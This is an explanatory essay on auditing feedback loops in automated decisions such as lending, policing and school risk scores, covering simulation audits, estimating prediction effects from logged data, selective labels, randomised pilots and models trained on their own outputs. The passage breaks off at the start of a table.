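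An audit needs more than the average gap across runs, because runs can differ widely. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups competing for scarce college places, where attending college gives people a high chance of moving up in society. When neither group has an advantage, the groups are equal on average in the long run, but chance still drives them apart temporarily. If one group has even a very small advantage from network effects, the separation can last.

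The auditor also needs a control, a second set of runs with the same seeds in which decisions don't affect later rounds. The difference between the two sets is the effect of the feedback. Without a control, the auditor can mistake noise for a growing gap. If a fair lender sees 1,000 applicants from each group in every round and approves half of them on average, the largest gap in approval rates over 20 rounds will typically be nearly five percentage points by chance.

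### One round of lending

Even a single simulated round can expose a problem that an audit of the decisions would miss. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether common fairness rules help the groups they are supposed to protect. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with records of who later failed to pay a debt. In their response model, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. A borrower with probability p of repaying therefore breaks even, on average, when

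75p − 150(1 − p) = 0, so p = 2/3

If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it profits only from people with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. A bank that aims only to maximise profit therefore lends only to people whose scores will rise on average. It also turns away people with a 67 to 80 percent chance of repaying, who would on average have gained from a loan.

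A fairness rule that makes the bank lend somewhat more to a disadvantaged group will help the additional borrowers. If the rule pushes lending further, the bank also lends to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, whose scores fall on average. Liu and colleagues plot an outcome curve in which the group's average score change rises to a peak as the bank lends to a larger share of the group, then declines, and can end below zero.

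Demographic parity requires equal approval rates for both groups, while equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity led to so much lending that Black applicants' average score fell. Equal opportunity changed their scores about as much as profit maximisation did, and did not lower the average. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank needed a 91 percent chance of repayment to break even, and it lent so cautiously that neither rule lowered the average score.

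Demographic parity equalizes approval rates, so an auditor who compared them at launch would have found no gap, even in the case where the loans lowered Black applicants' scores. That harm appears only after borrowers repay or default.

The result also depends heavily on the response model. If a default cost the borrower 300 points instead of 150, the borrower's break-even point would also be 80 percent, and lending beyond the bank's own cutoff would no longer help anyone on average. The figures of 75 and 150 are assumptions, as is the rule that a rejected applicant's score stays the same, although Liu and colleagues suggest that a refusal lowers a real score only slightly. They deliberately simulated one round, since over longer periods the state of the economy might matter more than the bank's lending rule.

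Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) applied the same idea to the choice between candidate rules in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. Lenders commonly compare the profit and fairness of several rules on old data and pick a compromise. Using a response model adapted from Liu and colleagues, the three examined whether that comparison still holds after borrowers react. They proved that a rule that looked like a reasonable compromise before launch can turn out worse than a fairer one for the lender, the applicants or both, and better for neither.

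Liu's figures help explain why. An applicant with a 79 percent chance of repaying is just below the bank's cutoff. Lending to this person costs the bank, on average, a twentieth of what it earns on a repaid loan. But the applicant's score rises by about 28 points on average, so the bank later has a more creditworthy customer. Valdrighi and colleagues' basic result covers fairness rules that never lower any group's approval rate. If a rule also lowers the advantaged group's rate, the lender's gain from one group must outweigh its loss from the other for the result to hold.

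They also found that accuracy can mislead auditors when the lender uses it to measure its own success. Accuracy can rise because applicants have become less creditworthy, since someone who is almost certain to default is easy to classify. The radiotherapy model in the previous section became more accurate in much the same way.

### Many rounds

*Fairness Is Not Static*, a 2020 paper by D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, extended the lending problem and two others to many rounds. Google released the free software behind it so that other developers could build similar simulations (Srinivasan, 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). In the lending version, a bank repeatedly sets cutoffs, borrowers repay or default at random according to their chances of repaying, and their credit scores change before they apply again.

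Over many rounds, a bank that followed equal opportunity sometimes used a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising bank would have. More of that group's loans went bad, and the credit gap ended wider than under profit maximisation. Liu and colleagues had proved that equal opportunity could do this, although it did not in their own credit-score experiment.

But the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. An auditor would conclude that the fairness rule hurt the group if they measured credit scores, but helped it if they counted loans. The auditor has to choose the measure of harm along with the failure threshold, because running more simulations can't settle which measure to use.

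Srinivasan also reports that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity in every round and violate it over the whole period. The table gives a made-up example. Each cell shows how many of the applicants who would have repaid received a loan.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Group 2 | 150 of 300 (50%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

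An auditor who tested the bank every year would find no gap in either year. Over the two years combined, however, creditworthy applicants in group 2 were 20 percentage points less likely to get a loan, because most of them applied in the year when the bank was strict. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because the groups' makeup changes between rounds, which feedback tends to cause. Even an audit in every round can therefore miss a gap if nobody pools the results across rounds.

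*ML fairness gym* (Listik, 2020) outlines the other two problems. In college admissions, applicants can pay to raise their scores without becoming better qualified. As in Jin and colleagues' example, a cutoff that looks accurate on old scores can later shut out qualified applicants, here those who can't afford to raise their scores.

In attention allocation, an agent has too few inspectors, officers or moderators to watch every site and must choose where to look for harmful incidents. Suppose site A has ten incidents a day and site B has eight, and a single inspector always goes where the recorded number is higher. On the first day, A gets all the attention. What happens next depends entirely on the response model:

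- If each visit reduces a site's daily incidents by one, each day of neglect adds one, and the inspector knows both numbers, the sites draw level after a day. From then on, each gets about half of the visits.
- If visits prevent nothing and the inspector learns only about the site visited, B's record stays at eight. A gets every visit indefinitely, even if B's true number later rises to twelve.

So a rule that looks unfair in a snapshot can look either fair or unfair in simulation. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a static or single-step analysis gives an incomplete picture of the long-term consequences in all three problems.

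### Searching over settings

Developers seldom know how strongly people will react to a system. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that simulates many combinations of design choices and assumptions, called configurations, and then estimates which choices and assumptions most influence the gap.

The tool repeats the simulation for each configuration until the 95 percent margin of error of the average result is less than 5 percent of that average. In the main analysis, the result of a run is the largest increase in the gap over its starting value. The tool then fits a regression that predicts this increase from the settings, and calculates how much of the variation between configurations each setting explains.

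| Case study | Configurations | Runs | Most influential setting | Variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | 6,844 | Lending rule | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | 1,780 | Type of prediction model | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | 2,304 | Share of crimes that police discover outside hotspots | 69% |

In the lending study, choosing equal opportunity over maximising profit made the largest increase in the approval gap about 2.5 percentage points bigger. The gap grew modestly in most configurations. On average, it was 3.2 percent wider at the end of a run than at the start, but in about one configuration in six it widened by at least 10 percent.

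The opioid study concerned software that scores patients' risk of addiction and shows the score to doctors and pharmacists. A patient who receives too little pain relief may visit more doctors, and the software can treat those visits as a sign of addiction. Across all configurations, the gap between men's and women's average scores grew from 0.25 percent to 2.9 percent. It grew much more with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, than with a neural network. An auditor comparing the two models at launch would have had little reason to prefer either.

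Disparities grew most in the policing study, where the difference between districts in how heavily the software targeted them rose from 0.7 percent to 21.5 percent on average, the pattern Laufer warned about. However, She and colleagues assumed that police discover 80 to 100 percent of crimes in hotspots and only 20 to 50 percent elsewhere, which makes police 1.6 to 5 times as likely to discover a crime in a hotspot. In their Oakland simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that targeting a square raised its recorded crime by only 20 percent. Patrols in the new study also can't deter crime. The range of assumptions therefore leaves out the weaker feedback loops that the Los Angeles trial gave some reason to expect.

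The range tested for lending has a similar gap. A default in FairSense lowers a borrower's score by 16 to 40 points, compared with 150 in the study by Liu and colleagues. The size of this penalty explained only about 1 percent of the variation, but it might have explained much more over a wider range. A ranking of the most influential parameters applies only within the ranges the auditor tested.

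In the lending and opioid studies, the most influential setting was a design choice, so a developer could use the results to choose the better rule or model without knowing exactly how people would react. In the policing study, the most influential setting was a fact about police work, and an auditor who got it wrong would also get the forecast wrong.

In the lending study, the tool stopped after an average of nine runs per configuration. That is enough to estimate an average when runs closely resemble one another, but a failure that occurs in one run out of twenty has about a 63 percent chance of not appearing in any of the nine. An auditor who cares about rare bad outcomes needs many more runs and a stopping rule designed for the tail of the distribution.

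Computing time is a manageable obstacle. The full lending study took 2.3 hours and the policing study about 119. To shorten this, the tool can choose a small set of configurations in which every pair of parameter values appears together at least once. With ten yes-or-no parameters, 12 configurations are enough, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. For lending, 33 configurations took six minutes and gave a similar ranking of the important settings.

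### A small audit in numbers

A lender's new model adds one percentage point to the gap in rejection rates in every round. The auditor believes the loop gain is between 0.8 and 1.1. In each round, 5,000 people from each group apply and the lender approves about half, so chance also shifts the gap, with a standard deviation of one point. These chance shifts feed into later rounds like the rest of the gap.

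The auditor fixes the rule in advance: the lender fails if, after 20 rounds, the gap exceeds ten points in more than 5 percent of runs. This example is so simple that formulas can replace the simulation. With loop gain g, and for any g other than 1,

average gap = (1 − g²⁰) / (1 − g)

standard deviation = √[(1 − g⁴⁰) / (1 − g²)]

| Loop gain | Average gap after 20 rounds | Runs with a gap above 10 points | Verdict |
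|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.9 points | 0.1% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 6.4 | 3% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 8.8 | 30% | Fail |
| 0.95 | 12.8 | 83% | Fail |
| 1.00 | 20.0 | 99% | Fail |
| 1.05 | 33.1 | over 99% | Fail |
| 1.10 | 57.3 | over 99% | Fail |

In the control without feedback, the average gap stays at one point and almost no run exceeds ten points. Feedback therefore causes nearly all of the growth, including at gains below one.

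The auditor needs the whole distribution because the average can hide large gaps. In the row for 0.90, the average gap is below the threshold, but almost a third of runs end above it. Chance matters even more when the gain is high. At 1.10, a lender with no bias would end more than ten points from equality, in one direction or the other, in about half of the runs, though the average gap across those runs would be zero.

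The verdict changes from pass to fail at a gain of about 0.86. An auditor who thought the gain was between 0.80 and 0.85 would approve the lender, while one who thought it was between 0.95 and 1.10 would reject it. About four-fifths of the original range fails, so an auditor using that range can't honestly report a pass. If the lender's own staff choose the range, they can largely determine the verdict.

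The number of rounds simulated and the assumption about whether the model's bias recurs matter almost as much. Stopping after ten rounds would cut the share of failing runs at a gain of 0.90 from 30 percent to about 5 percent. If the bias affected only the first round, instead of adding a point every round, the lender would pass at every gain in the table up to 1.00. The launch data could be identical whether or not the bias recurs, so the auditor would have to find that out from the model's design.

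### The response model is a guess

The main objection to simulation audits is that their authors make up the response models. Pagan and colleagues complain that proposed long-term remedies for unfairness rest on ad hoc models, which makes it hard to compare their assumptions or to work out what drives the feedback. A practical reason for this is the lack of datasets that follow people over time, which is why *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) ran its experiments on static data with simulated reactions.

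She and colleagues did not test their forecasts against a real deployment either. They point out that this would mean running a system under every configuration on real people, which would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. Instead, they checked that their results agreed with earlier work by Liu and colleagues on lending and by Ensign and colleagues on policing. This agreement is weak evidence, because they had based their response models partly on those same papers. It suggests that the software works as intended, but it adds no support for the original assumptions.

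Choosing the right numbers isn't enough, because people can react in entirely different ways. In the admissions problem described above, applicants respond to a cutoff by inflating their scores. In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making*, a 2020 paper that Microsoft Research summarises on its website, they respond by deciding whether to become qualified at all. Suppose qualified students in one group score above 1200 on an admissions test, and qualified students in another score above 1500. A university that sets its cutoff at 1400 rejects many qualified students from the first group. Fewer students in that group then think it worthwhile to study, so the university sees fewer qualified applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500 and raises the cutoff to 1500, which discourages the first group even more.

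The two response models lead to different advice. Subsidising the cost of responding helps the disadvantaged group if people respond by becoming qualified, but it can leave that group worse off if people only inflate their scores. An auditor who simulated the wrong response could recommend a harmful policy, no matter how many random seeds they used.

Response models may also leave out reactions. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff and colleagues note that existing research mainly models how decisions change applicants' qualifications, such as their credit scores. Their simulation adds social influence between people. If someone's rejection also discourages friends from applying, a simulation that treats every applicant separately will miss that effect.

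She and colleagues reply that an auditor doesn't need a perfectly accurate response model. The auditor can treat uncertain quantities as parameters and vary them in the simulation to see which affect the result. This is a good reply when the verdict is the same across a wide range of values, as it would be for the lender above if every plausible gain were below 0.85. It is much weaker when people react in a way nobody anticipated, since varying the size of a credit-score penalty will never reveal that rejected applicants have stopped applying. An auditor can reduce this risk by running several response models with different structures, ideally including one from a critic of the system.

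Another reply is to calibrate the response model on a past deployment. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) introduces a training method that uses records of what happened after an existing classifier made its predictions, so it needs no formula for how decisions affect people later. Similarly, a lender replacing a ten-year-old model could start a simulation with the applicants of ten years ago, run the old model, and check whether the simulated gap matches the one that actually developed. A response model that fails this test is unsuitable, but one that passes may still be wrong about the new system, particularly if the new system makes very different decisions. An organisation launching its first system will have no such records.

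Simulation is most defensible when auditors use it to find failures rather than to certify safety. An auditor needs only one plausible response model under which a system fails to show that it is unsafe to launch without further checks, but showing that it is safe would require covering every plausible response, which nobody can do. VentureBeat's *Google's ML-fairness-gym lets researchers study the long-term effects of AI's decisions* reports a similar caution from the software's developers, who say that the best policy in a simulation won't necessarily be the best in the real world.

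A simulated failure is evidence of a problem only if the simulation makes plausible assumptions about how people or records respond to the system. An auditor free to choose any assumptions could make almost any system fail. Laufer's gap of 63 points, for example, came from an update rule that does not match how the tools in question calculate their scores. Anyone who reports a simulated failure should therefore explain why people or records might behave as the simulation assumes.

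For the lender above, the most useful result is probably 0.86. Before the simulation, the lender knew it had a one-point gap and was vaguely worried about feedback. Now it knows that it needs to measure the gain, and how precisely. Evidence that put the gain between 0.7 and 0.8 would settle the matter, but a range of 0.8 to 0.9 would not, because it includes 0.86.

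## When data gathered before launch can reveal the loop

Most new models replace an older one, so an organisation planning a launch may already have years of records on how people fared after receiving a prediction. Those records may show how strong a feedback loop is, but that depends more on how the old model made its predictions than on how many records there are.

### The effect of a prediction

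Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when past records are enough. They study outcome loops, such as the lender whose higher interest rates make default likelier. The quantity they want to learn is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

X stands for a person's features, Ŷ for the prediction and Y for the outcome. The "do" means someone sets the prediction to ŷ, whatever the model would have produced. M is the average outcome for people with features x if their prediction were set to ŷ. An auditor who knew M could calculate the new model's prediction for each past applicant, then the expected outcome, before launch.

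A prediction can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and offers them extra care, which makes readmission less likely.

In the simplest case the effect is linear:

Y = g₁(X) + αŶ

Each point of predicted risk then adds α points of real risk. If the lender keeps retraining on the results, each new prediction includes α times the previous one, so α is the loop gain, which was 0.3 in the earlier example of self-fulfilling loan predictions. For a loop of this kind, learning M would give the lender the number its simulation audit lacked.

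### Two explanations for the same records

Suppose a lender's old model predicts that 10 percent of applicants with light debts will default and 30 percent of those with heavy debts, and that they default at exactly those rates. One explanation is that debts cause the defaults and predictions have no effect. Another is that half of the risk comes from the debts and half from the prediction, through the interest rate:

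risk = 0.5x + 0.5ŷ, where x is 10 for light debts and 30 for heavy ones

Both explanations fit the records perfectly. But if a new model predicted 20 percent for everyone, the default rates would stay at 10 and 30 percent under the first explanation, where the loop gain is zero, and move to 15 and 25 percent under the second, where it is 0.5. Ten million more records like these would not help us tell which explanation is right, because every applicant with heavy debts received the same prediction.

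Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. M is not identifiable without further assumptions if predictions affect outcomes at all and the old model was deterministic, meaning that the same features always produced the same prediction. The proof constructs an alternative to M that replaces ŷ with the old model's prediction for x. This alternative matches M on all the old data but gives the wrong answer once a new model makes different predictions.

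### The cost of ignoring the effect

An auditor could leave predictions out and estimate outcomes from features alone, which amounts to assuming that people will respond to the new model as they did to the old one. For a linear effect, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues derive how much this costs. If the auditor measures error by its square, the extra error is

α² × average of (new prediction − old prediction)²

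For other suitably smooth measures of error, the extra error lies between two fixed multiples of this amount.

If α is 0.3 and the new model's predictions differ from the old model's by 10 points for everyone, each forecast is off by 3 points and the squared error is 9. If the predictions differ by 20 points, each forecast is off by 6 points and the squared error is 36. Doubling α to 0.6 as well would raise the squared error to 144.

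The error in the forecast gap between groups depends on how the new model changes each group's predictions. If it raises one group's predictions by 5 points and lowers the other's by 5, the forecast gap in default rates is off by 3 points when α is 0.3. If it raises both by 5, the two errors cancel and the forecast gap is correct. Old records can therefore be used to forecast the gap fairly well for a minor update, but poorly for a model that ranks the groups differently.

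### Randomness, complexity and cutoffs

Random variation in the old predictions is the most reliable way to distinguish the two explanations. If the lender had added random noise to its predictions, some applicants with heavy debts would have received a prediction of 20 percent instead of 30. A default rate of 30 percent among them would support the first explanation, and a rate of 25 percent would support the second.

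The formal requirement is output overlap, which means that for each person, the old model must have had some chance of making the prediction that the new model will make. Some organisations add random noise to predictions to protect privacy. If that noise has no upper limit, the old records can in principle support conclusions about any new model, although very large deviations will be rare. If the noise is at most 5 points, the records support conclusions only about new models whose predictions stay within 5 points of the old model's.

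Random decisions can take the place of random predictions if the predictions affect people only through the decisions. In Michigan, the random assignment of judges provided this randomness for prison sentences. Noise in the features can also help. An exam score is an imperfect measure of ability, so two equally able students may receive different predictions. To use this variation, the analyst needs to know how the measurement error behaves.

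A deterministic model can still leave usable records if it is overparameterised, meaning more complex than the real relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose the lender's old model was ŷ = 0.7x + 0.01x², and the true risk is again 0.5x + 0.5ŷ. The recorded default rates then follow 0.85x + 0.005x². If debts alone affect default linearly, the x² term in the default rates can only have come from the predictions. Its coefficient is half the one in the old model, so α is 0.5.

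This reasoning assumes that debts affect default along a straight line. If the true relationship were the curve 0.85x + 0.005x² and predictions had no effect, the records would be identical. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect the condition to hold often because modern models are complex. But developers usually choose a complex model because they think the world is complex too, so a curve that looks like an effect of the model may be part of the true relationship. An auditor who has no separate evidence about that relationship shouldn't approve a launch on this basis.

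Discrete predictions help because they create cutoffs. If a lender labels applicants high-risk above a 20 percent chance of default, applicants at 19.9 and 20.1 percent are almost identical, but only those at 20.1 percent pay the higher rate. A jump in defaults from 20 to 24 percent at the cutoff would mean that the label adds four percentage points. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, is valid only if everything else that affects default changes smoothly around the cutoff. To apply the four-point estimate to people far from the cutoff, an auditor must also assume that the label has the same effect on everyone.

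Schools are a possible application. Some American districts predict which pupils will graduate and spend more on those at risk, as Kehrenberg and colleagues describe. Wisconsin ran such a system from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It gave schools each pupil's estimated probability of graduating on time and a risk category of low, moderate or high. Pupils just above and just below a category boundary have nearly the same estimated probability, so a jump in graduation rates there would be an effect of the category. However, the state did not systematically record how schools responded, so if there were no jump, nobody could tell whether schools had ignored the category or had offered help that didn't work.

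Criminal risk tools based on a few points fit this condition poorly. A single item, such as a pending charge in the PSA, can move someone across a boundary, so defendants on either side can differ in important ways.

### Recovering a planted effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their conditions on Census records of about 196,000 people in California. The features were real, but they simulated the effect of predictions on income. They trained an old model on the real incomes and a new one on randomly shuffled incomes, so that the two made very different predictions. Then they fitted another model to the old records, once with the old prediction as an input and once without, and tested how well each version forecast outcomes under the new model.

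When the old model was deterministic and linear, including its prediction made the forecasts worse. The fitted model attributed everything to the prediction and estimated the strength of its effect as 1 + α instead of α. With α = 0.5, an auditor who took that estimate for the loop gain would report 1.5 and predict that the gap would keep growing, when it would actually settle.

The researchers then changed the old model by adding random noise, giving it squares and products of the features, or rounding its predictions to four values. With any one of these changes, the forecasts became as accurate as those of a model trained directly on outcomes under the new system. With the full dataset, even a little noise was enough. With 5,000 records, the forecasts became worse and more erratic as the new model differed more from the old one, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model in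 small steps.

The researchers also fitted a model of the wrong form on three datasets, including one of credit records. Including the prediction still helped, except when its true effect was very weak. The old model's accuracy could then appear as influence in the fitted model, so an auditor would be more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a strong loop. Because the researchers added every effect to the data themselves, the experiments cannot show how often real records meet the conditions.

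### Loops that the method leaves out

The theory assumes that predictions change outcomes but not people's features, and that the same mix of people keeps arriving. It therefore doesn't cover the parolee whose record grows or the voice assistant that loses users with an accent.

A parole agency could partly get around this by treating the next risk score as the outcome. It could estimate how much one score raises the next by comparing the scores, a year later, of parolees who started just above and just below a supervision cutoff. The estimate would be biased if stricter supervision sent more people back to prison before their reassessment, so the agency would need to follow those people too.

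The theory also requires records of everything that influenced both the prediction and the outcome. If loan officers raised some applicants' scores after an interview without recording why, a higher default rate among those applicants might reflect what the officers noticed.

A further assumption is that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analyse an exception in which people's friends resemble them and so receive similar predictions. Suppose each point of predicted risk raises a person's own risk by 0.3 points, and each point in their friends' average prediction raises it by another 0.2. Records from a full deployment would show a combined effect of 0.5, the right figure for forecasting another full deployment. An experiment that changed the predictions for only a few isolated people would show an effect of 0.3.

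### Outcomes that nobody observes

Rejected applicants leave no repayment records, a problem researchers call selective labels. Courts have the same problem with defendants who stay in jail. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a zero gap among accepted people does not imply a zero gap overall.

Records of accepted applicants alone cannot reveal a gap in equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who would repay. Suppose 100 people in each group would repay, and the lender approves 90 of them in one group and 50 in the other. The true gap is 40 percentage points, but both groups have an approval rate of 100 percent in the accepted records because those records include only people who were approved.

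An auditor can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but this can create a false gap between groups. When the auditor estimates the share of each group that would repay, the error is the group's rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error among its rejected applicants. Suppose the lender rejects 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, and the auditor overestimates repayment among rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both. The estimated share is then 5 points too high for the first group and 2 points too high for the second, so the estimated gap is off by 3 points even though the prediction error was the same for both groups.

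Valdrighi and colleagues simulated lending with several learning algorithms. Three that measured fairness only among accepted applicants ended with true equal-opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 points, no better overall than the 38-point gap of an algorithm that ignored fairness. Their own method weights past outcomes to estimate its errors on rejected people and rewards the lender for accepting a wider range of applicants. It reduced the gap to 3 points, but the lender's profit fell from about 620 to about 250, on starting funds of 1,000. In a simulation of school admissions, the method left a 12-point gap in the share of students who were qualified, well above the target of 5.

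This method learns by trying out decisions on applicants, so an auditor can't yet run it before launch. The researchers leave a version that uses only historical records to future work.

When outcomes are missing for rejected applicants, retraining the model can keep those applicants excluded. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a population in which everyone would repay, but the current model accepts only one type of applicant, who make up 10 percent of the population. Retraining on complete data would produce a model that accepts everyone, but retraining only on data from accepted applicants makes the model favour that type as strongly as it can, so the other 90 percent stay excluded. Predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour in this example.

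Their remedy is to put limits on the unknown outcomes. If similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, someone just below the cutoff cannot have a very different chance from someone just above it. In their lending simulation, this narrowed the average range for a rejected applicant's chance of repaying to about 8 percentage points. But the auditor must know how quickly that chance can change as features change, and can't learn this from records of accepted applicants, which contain nothing about people below the cutoff.

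Accepting some applicants at random can provide the data needed to estimate the maximum rate of change. In one test, the true maximum was 0.15. The method's cautious upper estimate averaged 0.46 with 200 random acceptances, 0.29 with 2,000, and 0.21 with 10,000. These estimates assume that repayment follows a standard S-shaped curve. A small random sample is much better than none, but it leaves a wide range of possible outcomes for rejected applicants.

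### Guarantees from past decisions

If an old system made its decisions partly at random, an auditor can reweight its records to estimate the effects of a new system. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* does this with an algorithm called ELF. ELF multiplies each recorded outcome by the new model's probability of making the recorded prediction, divided by the old model's probability.

Suppose the old system approved a certain type of applicant 20 percent of the time and the new one would approve them 60 percent of the time. Two years later, approved applicants have average savings of $10,000 and rejected ones $4,000. Each approved applicant gets a weight of 3 and each rejected one a weight of 0.5. The weighted average is 0.2 × 3 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 4,000, or $7,600, compared with $5,200 under the old system.

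ELF uses part of the data to choose a model and the rest to test it. It returns the model only if the test shows, at a confidence level the user chooses, that the model meets the fairness requirement. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. This is useful for an audit because an inconclusive result does not count as a pass.

The experiments used records of young people leaving foster care, with simulated long-term effects. A new model was required to leave neither Black nor white people worse off on average than the old one did, with at most a 10 percent chance of error for each group. In the main experiment, over 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke this requirement. Algorithms that enforced ordinary one-time fairness rules always broke it for at least one group. ELF returned no model when it had fewer than 1,000 records, and it returned one 91 percent of the time when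 it had 4,096. It needed more data when predictions had less influence on people's later lives.

That requirement might not prevent compounding bias. If one group gained $100 and the other $1,000, both would be better off and the gap would widen. An auditor would need to set a limit on the gap.

The guarantee also assumes that the world hasn't changed since the old system made its decisions, which is harder to believe when the outcomes took years to arrive. It requires that a given prediction has the same effect whichever model makes it, and that the old system had some chance of making each prediction the new one might make. The paper points out that many classifiers give every label a non-zero probability. Those probabilities don't meet the last requirement if a lender always chose the most likely label, because its decisions were then deterministic.

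### Small randomised pilots

If the old records lack randomness, an organisation can introduce it while collecting training data. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before any model exists, then testing whether outcomes differ between the groups that received different predictions.

They derive a formula for the number of people needed per group. If 20 percent of people default after a low-risk label and 24 percent after a high-risk one, the formula gives about 820. A pilot of that size would miss the effect about half the time, because the formula puts the expected result exactly at the threshold for significance. The sample-size formula used earlier for audits, which is set for 80 percent power, gives about 1,680.

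Detecting a loop is also much easier than measuring its gain. The lender in the simulation audit needed to know whether its gain was below 0.86. Suppose its loop runs entirely through defaults, and in a pilot the lender raises the predicted risk of a random half of its applicants by 10 percentage points. If the gain is 0.75, their default rate rises by 7.5 points, for example from 20 to 27.5 percent. The lender could detect this rise with about 500 people per group, but would need about 55,000 per group to narrow the gain to between 0.7 and 0.8. Raising predictions by 20 points instead would reduce that to about 15,000, but would do more harm to the people whose predictions the lender distorts.

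Real effects may be far smaller. Gower-Winter and Krempl analysed data from a fashion website that placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, and found a tiny effect in the men's data and none in the women's. In repeated samples of 100,000 from the men's data, their test detected the effect only 52 percent of the time.

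A pilot can show no average effect even when there is a loop that matters for fairness, because a high-risk label can harm one group and help another, and the two effects can cancel out. The organisation should therefore compare the effect between groups, which takes about four times as many people in total as detecting an average effect of the same size. It must also wait for outcomes, which can take years for a loan.

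Giving people random predictions can be unethical or illegal. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment. Less drastic designs involve randomising only near the cutoff, where the model's predictions are least certain, or approving a random few of the applicants it would reject. A trial can also leave the predictions unchanged and randomise how staff act on them, as Philadelphia's probation trial did.

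A small pilot can miss spillovers between people, and its participants may respond differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite.

### What the records must contain

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that public datasets rarely include the predictions people received, so researchers cannot use them to study these effects. An organisation that wants to check its next model before launch should log the following for everyone its current model assesses:

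- The features exactly as the model received them, before later updates overwrite them.
- The prediction, including any category that staff saw, and the version of the model that made it.
- The probability of that prediction or decision, if chance played any part. Reweighting is impossible without it.
- What staff did next, such as the interest rate they set or the level of supervision, and their reasons for any override.
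- The outcome and its date, or a note that a rejection left no outcome to observe.
- Whether the person was part of a random pilot.
- Group membership, stored securely and separately if the model may not use it.
- An identifier that links the person's successive assessments, and the date on which they left or stopped applying, if known.

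## Models trained on their own outputs or on users' reactions

A company that retrains a language model or an image classifier often controls much of the feedback loop. If it trains the next model partly on text or labels from the current one, bias passes between them by copying, which usually limits how much a small bias can grow. The company can measure how faithfully a model copies before anyone uses it. If the company trains on people's reactions to the outputs, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, the loop favours some outputs over others, which can multiply a small bias.

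### A ceiling on copied bias

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) begins with the example of photo tagging. Some people tag their pictures by hand and others let a model do it, and a developer later collects all the tags from the internet to train the next model. If the current model tends to label female doctors as nurses, its mistakes become training data. Google began watermarking its machine translations to reduce the risk of training on them.

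Whether the bias grows depends on how the model chooses a label when it is uncertain. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the most likely label will label all the women as nurses, which makes the next dataset more skewed. The skew doesn't grow if the model instead picks labels at random in the proportions it learned, because it then labels two-thirds of the women as nurses.

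Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the average bias of the model's outputs differs from that of its training data by at most δ, whatever labels the data carry. In each round, people label m new examples and the model labels k. If δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the model's average bias never departs from that of the original human data by more than

δ × (m + k)/m

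To see why, let D be the extra bias in the training data after many rounds, when new examples far outnumber the original ones. The model's outputs then have an extra bias of at most D + δ. They are k/(m + k) of the data, and the rest is human labels with no extra bias. So at the limit D = (D + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives D + δ = δ(m + k)/m. This is the ceiling b/(1 − g) from the linear rule, with δ as the fresh bias and the model's share of new labels as the loop gain. The gain stays below one as long as people supply some of the labels.

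This is the best case for a one-shot audit. An auditor measures δ once, on the first model, and the formula covers every later round. If δ is one percentage point and the model labels 80 percent of new examples, the bias can't exceed five points. If the model labels half of them, the limit is two points. A gap between two groups could grow by twice as much, because the groups' errors may go in opposite directions.

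Taori and Hashimoto tested the formula in three settings. In one, they trained a classifier on pictures of ten kinds of object and animal, with dogs in half of the pictures, and added 5,000 pictures in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the classifier labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it had labelled 80 percent of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it had labelled half. Both increases were within the ceiling. Accuracy also rose, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold.

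The other two settings were less stable. The table gives the results when the model labelled or wrote 80 percent of the new examples. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the text by completing sentences, using either sampling or beam search, which looks for the most likely completion.

| What was measured | Original data | First model | Last model | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
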